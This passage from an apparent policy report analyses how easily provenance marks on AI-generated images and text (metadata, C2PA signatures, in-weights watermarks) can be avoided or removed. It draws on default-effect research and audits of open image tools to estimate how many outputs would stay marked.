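Every signing arrangement described so far assumes that the mark is still on the file when someone checks it. An adversary who wants no mark at all can avoid it while making the file, by changing the tool, or remove it from the finished file. Customers of an online service can only remove marks, but users of an open tool can do either and will presumably choose whichever is cheaper:

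$$c = \min(c_{\text{avoid}},\ c_{\text{remove}})$$

The table ranks the marks from cheapest to most expensive to lose.

| Mark | Avoiding it in an open tool | Removing it from a finished file |
|---|---|---|
| Plain metadata | Change a setting | Re-save the file |
| Signed metadata | Use a copy that doesn't sign | Re-save the file |
| Watermark added after generation | Change a setting or a line of code | Process each file, with some loss of quality and possibly a trace |
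| In-weights watermark | Alter the model once, or load an unmarked one | Process each picture, or reword each text |

Most laboratory studies of watermarks measure $c_{\text{remove}}$, the effort needed to remove the mark. This hardly matters for determined misuse if an open tool adds its watermark in a separate step, because users can skip that step. The effort of avoiding the mark, $c_{\text{avoid}}$, is then close to zero however robust the watermark is. Robustness still helps the mark survive ordinary handling, and it matters more when the mark is in the weights or the generator runs on someone else's server.

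### Why re-saving a file defeats a signature

One part of harbour.png holds the compressed pixels, and other parts hold text, colour information and the manifest. A program that opens the file decodes the pixels into memory. When it saves the picture, it writes a new file from those pixels and copies the other parts only if its developers wrote code to do so. The new file can therefore show exactly the same harbour without containing the manifest.

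An adversary can delete a manifest without attacking the cryptography or having the private key, though forging one requires the key. The checker then has no hash to compare and no signature to test, so the file looks like any other unsigned file.

People often strip metadata by accident, as Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) note in *SynthID-Image*, Google DeepMind's account of its image watermark. Keeping metadata can therefore take more care than losing it. Susser and colleagues require only that a watermark be somewhat hard to remove, and they conclude that metadata does not meet even this requirement.

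### Watermarks added to finished pictures

SynthID-Image uses one neural network to add a signal to a finished picture and another to detect it. Google has marked more than ten billion images and video frames this way. Gowal and colleagues consider perfect security impossible and say they focused on making the most important attacks difficult and expensive.

Google DeepMind published tests of SynthID-O, a version of its SynthID watermark available to partners. With the detector set to flag one unmarked picture in 1,000, SynthID-O did better than the other methods tested on both picture quality and survival of everyday changes such as compression. Those tests assume that nobody is trying to remove the mark.

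*Model-Agnostic Watermark Removal in AI-Generated Images* (2026) describes an outside test of the watermark in 20 images from Google's Imagen 3 model. The test assumed an attacker who had only the marked images, without Google's detection code, and the results were checked through the Gemini chatbot. The watermark withstood one class of attack but failed against more advanced ones. Twenty images are enough to show that removal is possible, but too few to measure how often it would work.

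This result is consistent with the survey *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025), which concludes that many watermarking methods withstand only basic distortions. Free, packaged removal programs exist, so an adversary doesn't need the skill to reproduce the research.

### Stable Signature: a mark in the decoder

Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues, in *The Stable Signature* (2023), pointed out that disabling the original watermark in Stable Diffusion required changing one line of source code. They instead put the mark in the model's parameters.

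Models like Stable Diffusion first create a picture in compressed form, as a small grid of numbers. A component called the decoder then expands the grid into pixels. Fernandez and colleagues trained a separate network, the extractor, to read 48 hidden bits from a picture even after cropping or compression. They then adjusted the decoder to minimise

$$L = L_m + \lambda L_i$$

where $L_m$ measures how far the extracted bits are from the chosen signature, $L_i$ measures visible differences from the original decoder's picture, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. After this, every picture from the decoder carries the signature. The adjustment took one minute on a single graphics processor (GPU), which is a trivial cost for a maintainer.

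To test a picture, the detector counts how many of the 48 extracted bits match the signature. Each bit of an unmarked picture matches by chance half the time, so the probability of $\tau$ or more matches is

$$P(M \ge \tau) = \frac{1}{2^{48}} \sum_{i=\tau}^{48} \binom{48}{i}$$

For $\tau = 41$, the false-alarm rate is about three in ten million. With a stricter threshold, chosen to give one false alarm in a billion, the detector recognised 99% of unedited pictures, 84% of pictures cropped to a tenth of their area, and 65% of pictures that had been cropped, brightened and compressed.

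The method could also identify which user made a picture if the developer gave each user a separately marked copy. Fernandez and colleagues estimated that they could identify the right user among 100,000 for 98% of unedited pictures and 40% of heavily edited ones. But the developer would have to know who received each copy, which isn't possible with anonymous downloads.

Fernandez and colleagues also tried to remove the mark by altering the decoder, and found that picture quality suffered before the mark was gone. Hu, Jiang and colleagues at Duke University got a very different result in *Stable Signature is Unstable* (2024), which tested a marked version of Stable Diffusion 2.1. They assumed an attacker who had the model's weights and some ordinary unmarked pictures, but not the watermark detector. In one version of the test, the attacker also had the model's encoder, which compresses pictures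 into the model's internal form. In the other, the developer had withheld it.

The test used 100 pictures generated by each altered model. The detector was set to require about 77% of the mark's bits to match, which kept its false-alarm rate to at most one in 10,000. More than 94% of the pictures escaped detection in both versions. On average, fewer than 66% of the bits matched, compared with 50% expected by chance.

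Picture quality remained good. Hu and colleagues measured it with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a statistical comparison of two sets of pictures that gives a lower score when they are more alike. The altered models scored below 27.5 against the marked model's own pictures. At similar evasion rates, the altered models scored 18 with the encoder and 26 without it, while pictures compressed until the mark failed scored 61.

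The alteration took about 14 minutes on one professional GPU with the encoder and about six days, or 600 times as long, without it. Many people could still afford six days of computing, and withholding the encoder would also disable features that edit existing pictures. Stable Diffusion's encoder is public, so the shorter time applies to that model.

The attacker does this work once, and every later picture is free of the mark. Another method, which worked on finished pictures, took almost 11 minutes per picture and assumed access to the watermark detector. Even the six-day alteration would be quicker for anyone making more than about 800 pictures.

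Few adversaries would need to alter Stable Diffusion 2.1, since the unmarked version is also public. An in-weights mark takes effort to evade only if the developer never releases the model without it, and only while no comparable unmarked model is available.

More recent work puts marks in add-on weights called LoRAs, small files that change an image model's style. *AuthenLoRA* (2025) reports that more than 90% of the hidden bits were still readable after a marked add-on was merged with five public style add-ons. The bits also stayed almost perfectly readable after the weights were compressed. This suggests that these marks can survive the way hobbyists normally combine add-ons. But anyone who wants an unmarked picture can leave the marked add-on out.

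### In-weights marks in language models

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it scores every possible token, and a higher score makes a token more likely to come next. A common watermark uses a secret key to pick a "green" subset of tokens at each step and raises their scores slightly. Someone with the key can then check whether a text contains more green tokens than chance would produce.

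In a hosted service this happens outside the model. For an open model, researchers build the preference into the weights, for instance by training the model to imitate marked text. Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, tested whether such marks survive the changes that people routinely make to open models:

- *Quantization* stores the weights at lower precision, so that the model fits on cheaper hardware.
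- *Merging* combines the weights of two related models.
- *Fine-tuning* continues the training on new text.

They marked the open model Llama 2 7B in several ways, changed it, and had each version continue 100 news-style texts by 200 tokens. The table shows how many continuations the detector recognised when set to flag 5% of unmarked text by mistake. The "imitation" mark comes from training on marked text, and the "noise" mark from adding a secret random pattern to some of the weights.

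| Change to the model | Imitation mark | Noise mark |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% |
| Quantization to 4 bits | 98–99% | 95–97% |
| Equal merge with the unmarked original | 50% | 68% |
| Fine-tuning on web text, 500 steps | 35% | 48% |
| Fine-tuning on web text, 2,500 steps | 22% | 29% |
| Fine-tuning on mathematics, 2,500 steps | 55% | 66% |

Compression barely affects the marks, probably because it is designed to change the model's behaviour as little as possible. Fine-tuning damages them badly, even though nobody in those tests was trying to remove them. Merging the marked model with the original requires access to an unmarked copy, but when the original dominated the merge, detection of the imitation mark fell to 4%, no better than the false-alarm rate. Gloaguen and colleagues concluded that no existing method was durable enough.

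Some results from 2026 are better. Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026), in *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, used the newer Llama 3.1 8B and a stricter false-alarm rate of 1%. Ordinary fine-tuning cut detection from about 98% to 15–25% on the subject it covered, and to 28–40% on other subjects.

They then simulated a merge at every step of the marking process, which trained the model to keep its mark through later merges. With one common merging method, this raised detection by 25 percentage points on average and by up to 51 points. The process took the developer about six hours on eight GPUs, compared with four hours on four GPUs for the ordinary version. The merged models also carried a stronger mark than either of the fine-tuned models they combined, so merging restored some of the strength lost in fine-tuning.

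These losses would also affect indifferent users. Someone who downloads a popular fine-tuned version of a marked model may get no usable mark without choosing to remove it. This reduces $d$ in the coverage formula. Suppose half of a model's output comes from the original release, with 98% detection, and half from fine-tuned versions, with 30% detection. Then 64% of the output is traceable before any adversary tries to remove the mark.

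Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026) took another approach in *OpenStamp*. They changed only the model's last layer, which turns its internal state into token scores. The change favours different green lists in different contexts, and it picks similar lists for sentences with similar meanings, so that some of the signal survives rewording. The detector compares two versions of the model:

$$\text{LLR}(x) = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \frac{p_{\text{marked}}(x_t \mid x_{<t})}{p_{\text{original}}(x_t \mid x_{<t})}$$

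Here $x$ is a text of $T$ tokens. A high score means the marked model was more likely than the original to have written it.

After fine-tuning on instructions, detection at a 1% false-alarm rate stayed at 100% on news-style text but fell to 70% on the model's answers to instructions. Bakshi and colleagues also had another language model paraphrase the marked text, which left detection at 91% for Llama 2 7B and 79% for Mistral 7B. Longer fine-tuning on web text weakened every mark they tested, though OpenStamp's lasted best.

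Another test replaced the marked layer and retrained it on 800 million tokens. The model's perplexity, a measure of how unnatural its text is, was then 352, compared with 15 for the marked model. This attack degrades the text so much that an adversary has little reason to choose it when longer fine-tuning is available.

OpenStamp works only if the developer has never published the original weights, so developers can't add it to models that are already public. The developer also has to run the detector, because detection requires the original model. The detector's score has no guaranteed false-alarm rate for text from an unfamiliar source.

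The paraphrasing test assumes the attacker has a second language model. If that model is good enough and unmarked, the attacker could have used it to write the text in the first place. Marks in language models therefore restrain determined misusers only to the extent that the marked model is clearly better than the unmarked alternatives.

### Traces left by removal

Someone who removes a watermark to pass off a fake needs the result to look like an ordinary picture. Goonatilake and Ateniese (2026), in *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough*, set three conditions for success: the watermark check fails, the picture stays close to the original, and nothing shows that a removal took place. They tested six removal methods, two of which worked only on pictures from a particular image model. The attackers had marked pictures but no secret key, and the defenders had many labelled examples of each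 method's output.

The methods' success rates at removing the watermark ranged from 1% to 100%. But detectors trained separately for each method recognised at least 99% of the processed pictures, with a target false-alarm rate of 1%. In a stricter test of five methods on 150 pictures each, one method removed every watermark and kept every picture within the quality limit, but the detector caught all 150. Only one of the 750 pictures lost its watermark, stayed within the quality limit and evaded the detector.

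This is strong evidence that the methods leave traces, but recompression, which is common when people share pictures, is one of several things that limit its practical use. An earlier version of one detector recognised 93% of processed pictures after moderate compression and 75% after heavier compression. At a false alarm rate of one per 1,000 pictures, moderate compression reduced its detection rate from 98% to 28%.

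False alarms matter because removal is probably rare among the pictures a platform handles. If one picture in 1,000 has been through removal, and a detector has 99% detection and 1% false alarms, only about 9% of the pictures it flags will have been through removal. The stricter setting would raise this to about 50% for uncompressed pictures. A detector like this could help an investigator who already suspects a file, but it would be a poor basis for automatic labels.

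The defenders also knew which methods the attackers were using, and Goonatilake and Ateniese did not show that their detectors would recognise an unfamiliar one. When they adapted one method's output to escape a fixed detector, 99.97% of the pictures evaded it, although a newly trained detector could detect them again. They also proved that, under idealised assumptions, a mark can be removed without leaving a trace.

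*RemTraceNet* (2026) also reports detectable traces of specified removal methods, but its experiments do not cover every kind of harmless edit that might look similar. *Vanishing Watermarks* (2026), however, reports no obvious, consistent artefacts after removal. These results may be compatible, since a classifier trained on thousands of examples can learn differences that aren't obvious.

A removal trace would reveal less than the lost watermark did. Goonatilake and Ateniese trained their detectors on real photographs as well as AI-made pictures, so a positive result shows that someone processed the file but doesn't prove that AI made it. It also can't recover the name of the tool or the user. Someone who turns marking off in an open tool before generating a picture leaves no removal trace.

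### How many people would make the effort

The laboratory results are estimates of $c$, the effort needed to lose a mark. Coverage depends on $k_g$, the share of outputs on which a group leaves the mark in place, and $c$ is only half of what determines it. If $F_g(c)$ is the share of the group's outputs whose makers would not spend effort $c$, then

$$k_g = F_g(c)$$

None of these tests measured $F_g$, because the researchers did the removing and no ordinary users had to decide whether to bother.

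The tests also measure the effort needed by the first person to remove a mark. Hu and colleagues needed 14 minutes of computing, which would come to less than a second each if 1,000 people downloaded the altered model. Even a six-day removal, shared among 10,000 people, would come to under a minute each. Later users would only have to find and install the altered copy, which takes much the same effort whether the original mark was a line of text or a pattern in the weights. A mark that takes six days to remove would therefore keep hardly any additional determined misusers traceable compared with one that takes 14 minutes.

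## Studies of defaults and of people who opt out

Economists and psychologists have run studies in other settings that vary the default and count how many people opt out. Their results give a first estimate of $k_g$.

The coverage formula uses the share of people who stay with a default. Most studies instead emphasise how many more people end up with an option when it is the default than when they have to ask for it. That difference can be large even when most people reject the default.

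### Why people stay with a default

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) describes three mechanisms. Staying with a default takes less effort than changing it (*ease*). People may also read it as advice from whoever set it (*endorsement*). And they may treat it as something they already have, so that giving it up feels like a loss (*endowment*).

Effort, endowment and endorsement could all apply to ComfyUI's metadata. Turning it off takes some effort and means losing a useful feature, and users who notice the metadata may assume the developers had a good reason for it. A signature offers the ordinary user no such benefit, so endowment is probably weaker there.

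Much of the effort of changing a default is mental. *Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?* (Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani, 2018) reports an experiment that randomly assigned employees in Afghanistan to different versions of a savings account linked to their salary. Enrolling people by default raised participation by 40 percentage points, as much as a 50% matching contribution would have. The researchers attributed this mainly to the effort of thinking through the options and to present bias, the tendency to give too much weight to immediate burdens.

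*Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics* (Choukhmane, 2025) estimates the size of this reluctance. Its model of lifetime saving fits the behaviour of American and British workers if changing a pension default feels like paying about $250. Turning off a provenance mark takes less thought than choosing a pension, so the equivalent figure is probably much smaller. But an indifferent user gains nothing by turning the mark off, so even slight reluctance is enough to keep it on.

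### Pensions and organ donation

Madrian and Shea (2000), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied a large American health care and insurance company that changed its retirement savings plan on 1 April 1998. Until then, employees who wanted to save had to sign up, choose a contribution rate and pick their investments. The company automatically enrolled everyone hired after that date, at 3% of pay in a money market fund, unless they declined. They could change the rate or the investments at any time.

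Madrian and Shea compared people hired in the year before the change with those hired in the year after, when each group had been at the company for 3 to 15 months. Participation was 37% in the earlier group and 86% in the later one. The company had also dropped a one-year waiting period, but this seems to have had little effect. Among employees who had to sign up, participation was 48.7% for those who had the full waiting period and 49.4% for those whose wait the company had cut short.

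The default also influenced people who would have saved anyway. About 76% of participants in the later group contributed exactly 3%, compared with 11% in the earlier group. If the default had only drawn in people who would not otherwise have saved, about 53% of all the new employees would have contributed 3%, but 65% did. The additional 12% would probably have joined the plan and picked a different rate, but they kept the default.

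This is encouraging for default-on marking, because it shows that people can stay with a default even when they have some preference of their own. Other pension defaults have kept far fewer people. *Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) studied nine American plans, some of which also raised employees' contributions automatically over time, and found that only 40% of the employees with this default took the first increase. *Opt-in or Opt-out?* (Bucher-Koenen, Wallossek and Winter) found that automatically enrolling low-income employees in Germany's public pension system raised participation by 23 percentage points, although most people opted out. The share who stayed was therefore between 23% and 50%. The default had a weaker effect where opting out was easy and the incentive to stay was low, and a stronger one among people who didn't know whether they were enrolled.

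Organ donation is the best-known example of a default that nearly everyone keeps. Jachimowicz and colleagues cite a study in which Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein compared European countries where people must register as donors with those where the law presumes consent. In the four opt-in countries, between 4% and 28% of people had registered. In most of the opt-out countries, more than 98% had not objected, though in Sweden the figure was 86%.

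Johnson and Goldstein also asked 161 people online whether they would be organ donors. When people had to opt in, 42% agreed, and when they had to opt out, 82% stayed in. A third group had to choose without any default, and 79% agreed. So the opt-out default produced roughly what people would have chosen without one. A default for provenance marks may not match people's choices as well, because many people have never thought about the marks and some would refuse them.

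Consent rates also overstate the practical gain. Johnson and Goldstein estimated that presumed consent raised actual donations by about 16%, from 14.1 to 16.4 donors per million people. Steffel, Williams and Tannenbaum (2020) reviewed the later evidence in *Does changing defaults save lives?* and agreed that presumed consent raises donation, but as one factor among many. Similarly, a provenance mark that a user leaves on still has to survive distribution.

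### How large the effect is and what weakens it

Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 sets of results, covering 73,675 people, that compared opting in with opting out. On average, making an option the default raised its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations. Where people faced a yes-or-no choice, the increase was about 27 percentage points.

The results varied widely. Of the 58, 46 showed a significant effect in the expected direction, ten showed no significant effect, and in two the default backfired. Sampling error could account for only about 2% of the variation. *Generalizability of choice architecture interventions* (Szaszi, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that tested the same default on 11 pools of participants. The effect was significant in ten, but its size ranged from about 0.2 to 0.9 standard deviations. The paper also describes a colonoscopy programme in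 which fewer people attended when the clinic posted them an appointment than when they had to book their own.

Jachimowicz and colleagues found that defaults had stronger effects on consumer choices and weaker effects on environmental choices. Defaults also worked better where independent raters judged that people would see them as advice or as the status quo. The raters' scores for ease made no significant difference, but few of the studies deliberately varied how hard it was to opt out.

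Real policies differ greatly in how hard they make it to opt out. Chile once let people refuse organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity cards, and later required a notarised statement. The maintainers of an open tool can't make opting out harder in this way, because users will install a fork if that is easier.

Jachimowicz and colleagues cite evidence that people are less likely to accept a default from someone they distrust, which could matter if users come to see marking as surveillance. *The Limits of Defaults* (White et al., 2021) reports four experiments in which defaults had more influence when people had to decide quickly, and a trivial or absent advantage when they took longer. Jachimowicz and colleagues also suggest that people with strong preferences would resist defaults, but they lacked the data to test this. Determined misusers have strong preferences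 about being traced, so we can infer very little about them from the average effect.

Even for indifferent users, the average can mislead. Suppose a share $q$ of users would add a mark if they had to ask for it. Jachimowicz and colleagues used an arcsine scale to convert yes-or-no results into standard deviations, and reversing the conversion for an effect of size $\delta$ gives

$$k = \sin^2\left(\arcsin\sqrt{q} + \frac{\delta}{2}\right)$$

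With $\delta = 0.68$, the formula predicts that if half of users would request a mark, 81% of users would keep it once it became the default. If only 5% would request it, the prediction is 29%. This is probably far too low for provenance marks. For a country where 17% of people register as organ donors, the formula predicts that 48% would be donors under presumed consent, but in most countries with presumed consent more than 98% are.

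The most likely reason for the gap is that many studies make people answer a question, while most residents of a country with opt-out organ donation never see one. A person who saves a picture from an image generator doesn't see one either, so organ donation is probably the better comparison. If the program showed a pre-ticked "mark this image" box beside the save button, the average from the experiments would become more relevant and $k$ would probably fall.

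### Publication bias

A *nudge* changes how a choice is presented but leaves every option open, and a default is one kind. If researchers and journals tend to publish studies of nudges that worked, the average effect in published studies will be too high. This is a serious possibility for research on defaults too.

Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2021), in *The effectiveness of nudging*, combined more than 200 studies and found an average effect of 0.45 standard deviations, or 0.43 after a correction. Defaults had a larger effect, 0.62. Small studies tended to report larger effects, as would happen with publication bias. Mertens and colleagues estimated that moderate bias would reduce the overall average to 0.31 and that severe bias would leave little of it, but they thought the evidence only partly supported severe bias.

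*No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed the data with a method that averages over several models of publication bias. The overall effect fell to 0.04. For the category that includes defaults and other changes to how options are arranged, the estimate was 0.12, with a range from zero to 0.43, and the data fitted an effect and no effect about equally well. When the researchers used only the most precise result from each study, the estimate for this category rose to 0.23, and the data fitted an effect about three times as well as no effect. The reanalysis therefore doesn't settle whether this category of changes has an effect.

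The near-zero average depends partly on the corrected models' assumption that true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) points out that these models imply that nearly half of the true effects are negative, whereas 91% of the published effects are positive. The models therefore infer many unpublished failures. The same data would result if few nudges backfired, most did very little and some worked well. For the positive effects alone, Replication Index estimated an average of 0.37, with a range from 0.14 to 0.60.

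Data Colada, a blog about research methods, objected to averaging such different interventions. Maier and colleagues replied in Bayesian Spectacles' *Rejoinder* that, with hindsight, they would have titled their article "No Overall Evidence". They still estimated that only 21.5% of the effects in the data exceeded 0.3 after correction. *Signal vs. Noise* (Stehlík, 2025) summarises a larger review of 14 meta-analyses that also found no clear average effect after correction, and no reliable way to predict which nudges would succeed.

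The evidence for defaults is stronger than the evidence for nudges in general. In *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) reported average effects between −0.01 and 0.08 after correcting for publication bias, but named defaults as an exception. One of their correction methods, trim and fill, estimates which studies are missing and adds them back, and it lowered the average for all nudges to 0.08. Jachimowicz and colleagues had used the same method on defaults alone, and it raised their average from 0.68 to 0.80. They warned that such tests are unreliable when results vary this much, so the increase is only modest evidence that publication bias did not create the effect.

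The pension studies are stronger evidence because they use employers' records and compare large groups of people making real decisions. Publication bias is unlikely to explain a jump from 37% to 86% in one company's participation rate. But it could affect which companies' results become famous, and the smaller effects in recent pension papers suggest that the early results were near the top of the range.

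### Telemetry and forks without it

Telemetry, the usage data that many programs send to their makers by default, is a closer comparison to an image generator's provenance marks than pensions or organ registers are. Microsoft's code editor VS Code sends telemetry unless the user turns it off. VSCodium is a separate build of the same open source code with Microsoft's telemetry disabled, which makes it a good analogue of a fork that leaves out provenance marks.

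Reliable opt-out rates are hard to get, because people who turn telemetry off disappear from the data that would count them. If $R$ copies of a program report back and $N$ copies are in use, the opt-out rate is

$$1 - \frac{R}{N}$$

but the maker has to get $N$ from somewhere else. Requests for updates are one possible source, since many programs check for updates even when telemetry is off. Downloads are a poor substitute. One person may download every new version, an automated system may download thousands of copies, and a company may download one copy and install it on 500 machines. Comparing VSCodium's downloads with VS Code's would therefore not show what share of programmers had switched.

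Academic research on software has not filled the gap. *Privacy nudges for disclosure of personal information*, a review of experiments on how people share personal data, covered 84 nudges, only four of which were defaults.

Even a good count of VSCodium users would need adjusting before it could serve as an estimate of $k$. Switching to VSCodium has a drawback, because Microsoft doesn't license its extension marketplace, or some of its own extensions, for use with other editors. A fork of an image generator that removed only the marking code would have no such drawback, so switching would be more attractive. But people may object more strongly to telemetry, because it sends data to a company, while a mark stays in the user's own file until they share it. These differences work in opposite directions, and it isn't clear which is larger.

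The share of users who keep the mark can also differ from the share of outputs that carry it. Heavy users have more chances to discover a setting and more reason to care about it. Suppose that 90 occasional users make 10 pictures each and 95% of them leave the mark on, while 10 heavy users make 500 pictures each and 60% of them leave it on. Then 91.5% of users have kept the mark, but only about 65% of the pictures carry it. Surveys of users would overestimate $k$ whenever heavy users opt out more often, which seems likely for open image generators.

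### Estimates for indifferent users and casual evaders

The table gives rough ranges for $k_g$. They rest on analogies with other fields and could easily be wrong.

| Group | Closest evidence | Estimated $k_g$ |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent users | 86% took part in the plan studied by Madrian and Shea; 86% to over 99% did not object to organ donation | 0.85–0.99 |
| Casual evaders | 40% took the first automatic pension increase studied by Choi and colleagues; 23–50% stayed in the German scheme studied by Bucher-Koenen and colleagues | 0.25–0.5 |
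| Determined misusers | No direct evidence | 0–0.1 |

The range for indifferent users includes the 0.95 in the earlier worked example. The upper half of the range is probably safe to use for a mark that nobody sees and that does no visible harm. But if marking slowed the program down, made files much larger or led platforms to put an unwelcome label on people's pictures, some indifferent users would become casual evaders.

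Casual evaders are harder to estimate. The pension savers who opted out had a mild reason to do so, since contributions reduce take-home pay, and opting out took a little effort. Someone who would rather not have a label on their pictures is in roughly the same position. The worked example used 0.5 for casual evaders, which now looks slightly high. Lowering it to 0.35 would reduce harm-weighted coverage from 7.3% to 5.9%, and coverage of all outputs only from 21.6% to 21.3%.

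### Do determined misusers forget?

The best argument for expecting more from default-on marking is that motivated people often fail to act. NBER's *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools* reports that 24% of workers planned to save more soon, but only 3% did. If seven in eight people who plan to save more don't, perhaps many people who intend harm will also forget to turn off a mark.

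Some people planning misuse will leave default-on marking in place, but pension savers are a weak comparison for them. Putting off a pension decision for another week does almost no harm, and the benefit of making it is decades away. Someone preparing a fraudulent picture risks being caught as soon as they post it, and has probably planned precautions. They are also likely to think about the decision for longer, and White et al. found that defaults lose most of their influence when people do. People who cause harm on impulse may behave much more like pension savers. In this report's terms, they are indifferent users who happen to do harm, and default-on marking would catch many of them.

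Ignorance is probably a bigger source of error than forgetfulness. A misuser who doesn't know that the mark exists will leave it on as often as an indifferent user does. Let $u$ be the share of the determined group's outputs made by people who don't know about the mark, $k_I$ the value for indifferent users and $\varepsilon$ the rate at which informed misusers slip up. Then

$$k_D = u\,k_I + (1 - u)\,\varepsilon$$

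With $k_I = 0.95$ and $\varepsilon = 0.02$, the result is 11% if one output in ten comes from someone uninformed, and 3% if one in 100 does. The values of $u$ and $\varepsilon$ are invented, but at these levels awareness matters more than carelessness. Maintainers therefore face an awkward choice, because documenting the mark clearly is fair to users, especially those whose safety depends on anonymity, but also lowers $u$.

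Forgetting matters more when a misuser has to strip every file by hand. If someone forgets 2% of the time, independently for each file, the chance that at least one of 50 files keeps its mark is

$$1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 64\%$$

An investigator who can link the 50 files, for instance because they came from the same account, has a good chance of finding a marked one. Coverage for the person who made the files is still only 2% before any losses in distribution, so the formula understates what default-on marking could contribute to a long investigation.

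Someone who turns the mark off in the settings or installs a fork avoids most of this risk, because they only have to remember once. They could still leave the mark on by accident if they reinstall the official version on a new computer or install an update that resets the setting.

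## Audits of what open tools mark by default

The worked example assumed that 60% of outputs come from tools that mark by default ($d = 0.6$). For open tools, that figure is about right for plain metadata but far too high for watermarks and signatures.

### What happened to Stable Diffusion's watermark

Stable Diffusion, released in 2022, was the first large trial of default-on marking in an open tool. Its developers published the weights with a reference script for generating pictures from text descriptions. This script, and the one for version 2, put an invisible watermark in every picture to help viewers recognise it as machine-made. Fernandez and colleagues noted that users could disable the watermark by changing one line of code.

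Few people had to remove the watermark themselves. It came from the script, not the weights, and most hobbyists probably ran the weights in interfaces that other developers had written. Those interfaces had no watermark unless their developers thought to add it.

One widely used interface, commonly known by its developer's username, AUTOMATIC1111, once had a setting called "Do not add watermark to images". It was off by default, so the program was supposed to add a watermark, and a hint warned users who turned the setting on that "you may be behaving in an unethical manner". A later change, *Remove "do not add watermark to images" option*, deleted the setting, the warning and the watermarking library that the program used to install. None of the three deleted lines was code that writes a watermark, so the program had probably already stopped marking images, leaving the setting and its warning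 with no effect.

InvokeAI, another interface, openly left its watermark off by default. Its documentation page *Invisible Watermark and the NSFW Checker*, last updated in July 2023, describes an optional mode that hides the text "InvokeAI" in each picture, where anyone can read it with a single command. The page encourages people to use this mode for pictures they plan to share online, mainly because researchers worry that AI-made images will contaminate the training data for future models. It also warns that the watermark makes files somewhat larger and that some users think it lowers quality. It does not mention tracing misuse.

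The Diffusers library kept a default watermark for Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), but only for users who have installed a separate package. Stability AI's *stable diffusion xl refiner 1.0*, the download page for one of the SDXL models, includes the package in its installation command, so people who copy that command get marked pictures, while people who copy code from elsewhere may not. In the forum thread *Using Pony models with diffusers*, somebody asked how to adjust an unrelated setting for Pony, a family of models derived from SDXL, and the sample code in the reply included "add_watermarker=False". Anyone who uses that code will generate unmarked pictures, perhaps without learning that there was a watermark.

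Even with the package installed, users could get unmarked images. In the Hugging Face discussion *StableDiffusionXLPipeline's watermark introduces undesirable pixel noises in generated images*, one participant pointed out that the main SDXL program skipped the watermark when it output its result in compressed form, as people have it do when sending a picture to a second model for refinement. The program for that second step didn't add the watermark either, which the participant thought was a bug. A bug-fix release from around the same time also let users turn the watermark off.

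This watermark would be of limited use even if every picture carried it. Diffusers writes the same 48 bits each time, and the bits are in its public code. They might show that a picture came from SDXL software, but they can't identify the user. A forger could also add them to a photograph.

The mark disappeared in these cases because maintainers dropped it, other developers never copied it, a forum reply led users to turn it off, or a bug skipped it, not because a user wanted to avoid being traced. Each of these causes lowers $d$ and affects indifferent users as much as anyone else.

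### The Maastricht audit

Rijsbosch and colleagues at Maastricht University measured how many popular image systems mark their output. They first chose ten *end-to-end* providers, which run their own models in their own products, from the top Google results for "AI image generation". Each had to offer free generation in Europe. They found 30 more systems through the same search on Google and in Apple's App Store. Half of these used another company's model through an API, and half offered other people's models under their own brand.

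The last ten came from Hugging Face, the largest hosting site for open models. Five were *widgets*, boxes on a model's download page where visitors can try it, taken from the most downloaded image models that had one. The other five were trending *Spaces*, apps that people run on the site.

The researchers generated at least two pictures with each system, using its standard settings. One prompt was "A PhD student". The other asked for a deepfake photograph of Donald Trump in a McDonald's or, if the system refused, of a flood in Maastricht. They saved the pictures as an ordinary user would, then checked the files for metadata, C2PA manifests and the two watermarks for which they had found a detector: Google's, and the one from the open library that Stability AI and Black Forest Labs use. They also read each provider's documentation and any public code, and counted a system as marking its images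 if the documentation said it did.

| Group | Systems | Mark found or documented | Mark in only some pictures | No mark found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end providers | 10 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Services using another company's model through an API | 15 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Services offering other models under their own brand | 15 | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| Hugging Face widgets | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Hugging Face Spaces | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
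| Total | 50 | 14 | 5 | 31 |

The audit's headline figure of 38% counts all 19 systems with some marking. Without the five that marked only some of their pictures, it would be 28%. Many of the marks were easy to lose. Twelve systems used metadata, five of them in C2PA's signed form, and eight used a watermark, including one that used both. Six relied entirely on plain metadata.

The providers had not documented six of the eight watermarks, which the researchers found only with their detector for the open library. These companies had probably built on code from Stability AI or Black Forest Labs and kept its watermark without noticing, as an indifferent user would. But the researchers found no watermark in many other services that used the same developers' models.

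Pictures from the same family of models could be marked or unmarked depending on who ran the model. Eight systems in the sample named a FLUX model, made by Black Forest Labs, as their only image model. Mistral's assistant, Le Chat, attached C2PA credentials to its pictures, a Space called Flux-Pro-Unlimited wrote plain metadata, and Leonardo.Ai had a watermark in some pictures. The other five had no detectable mark, including a Space listed under Black Forest Labs' own name. Of the nine systems that named only Stable Diffusion models, three, including Stability AI's own DreamStudio, marked at least some pictures.

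The widgets are the closest thing in the audit to an open model in its most popular form. All five served models from the Stable Diffusion or FLUX families, whose developers offer a watermark, and none marked its output. This is what one would expect if the watermark is in the developer's code and the host runs the weights with its own code. But with a sample of only five, finding no marks would be consistent with as many as 45% of such widgets marking their output, even if the researchers had drawn the five at random.

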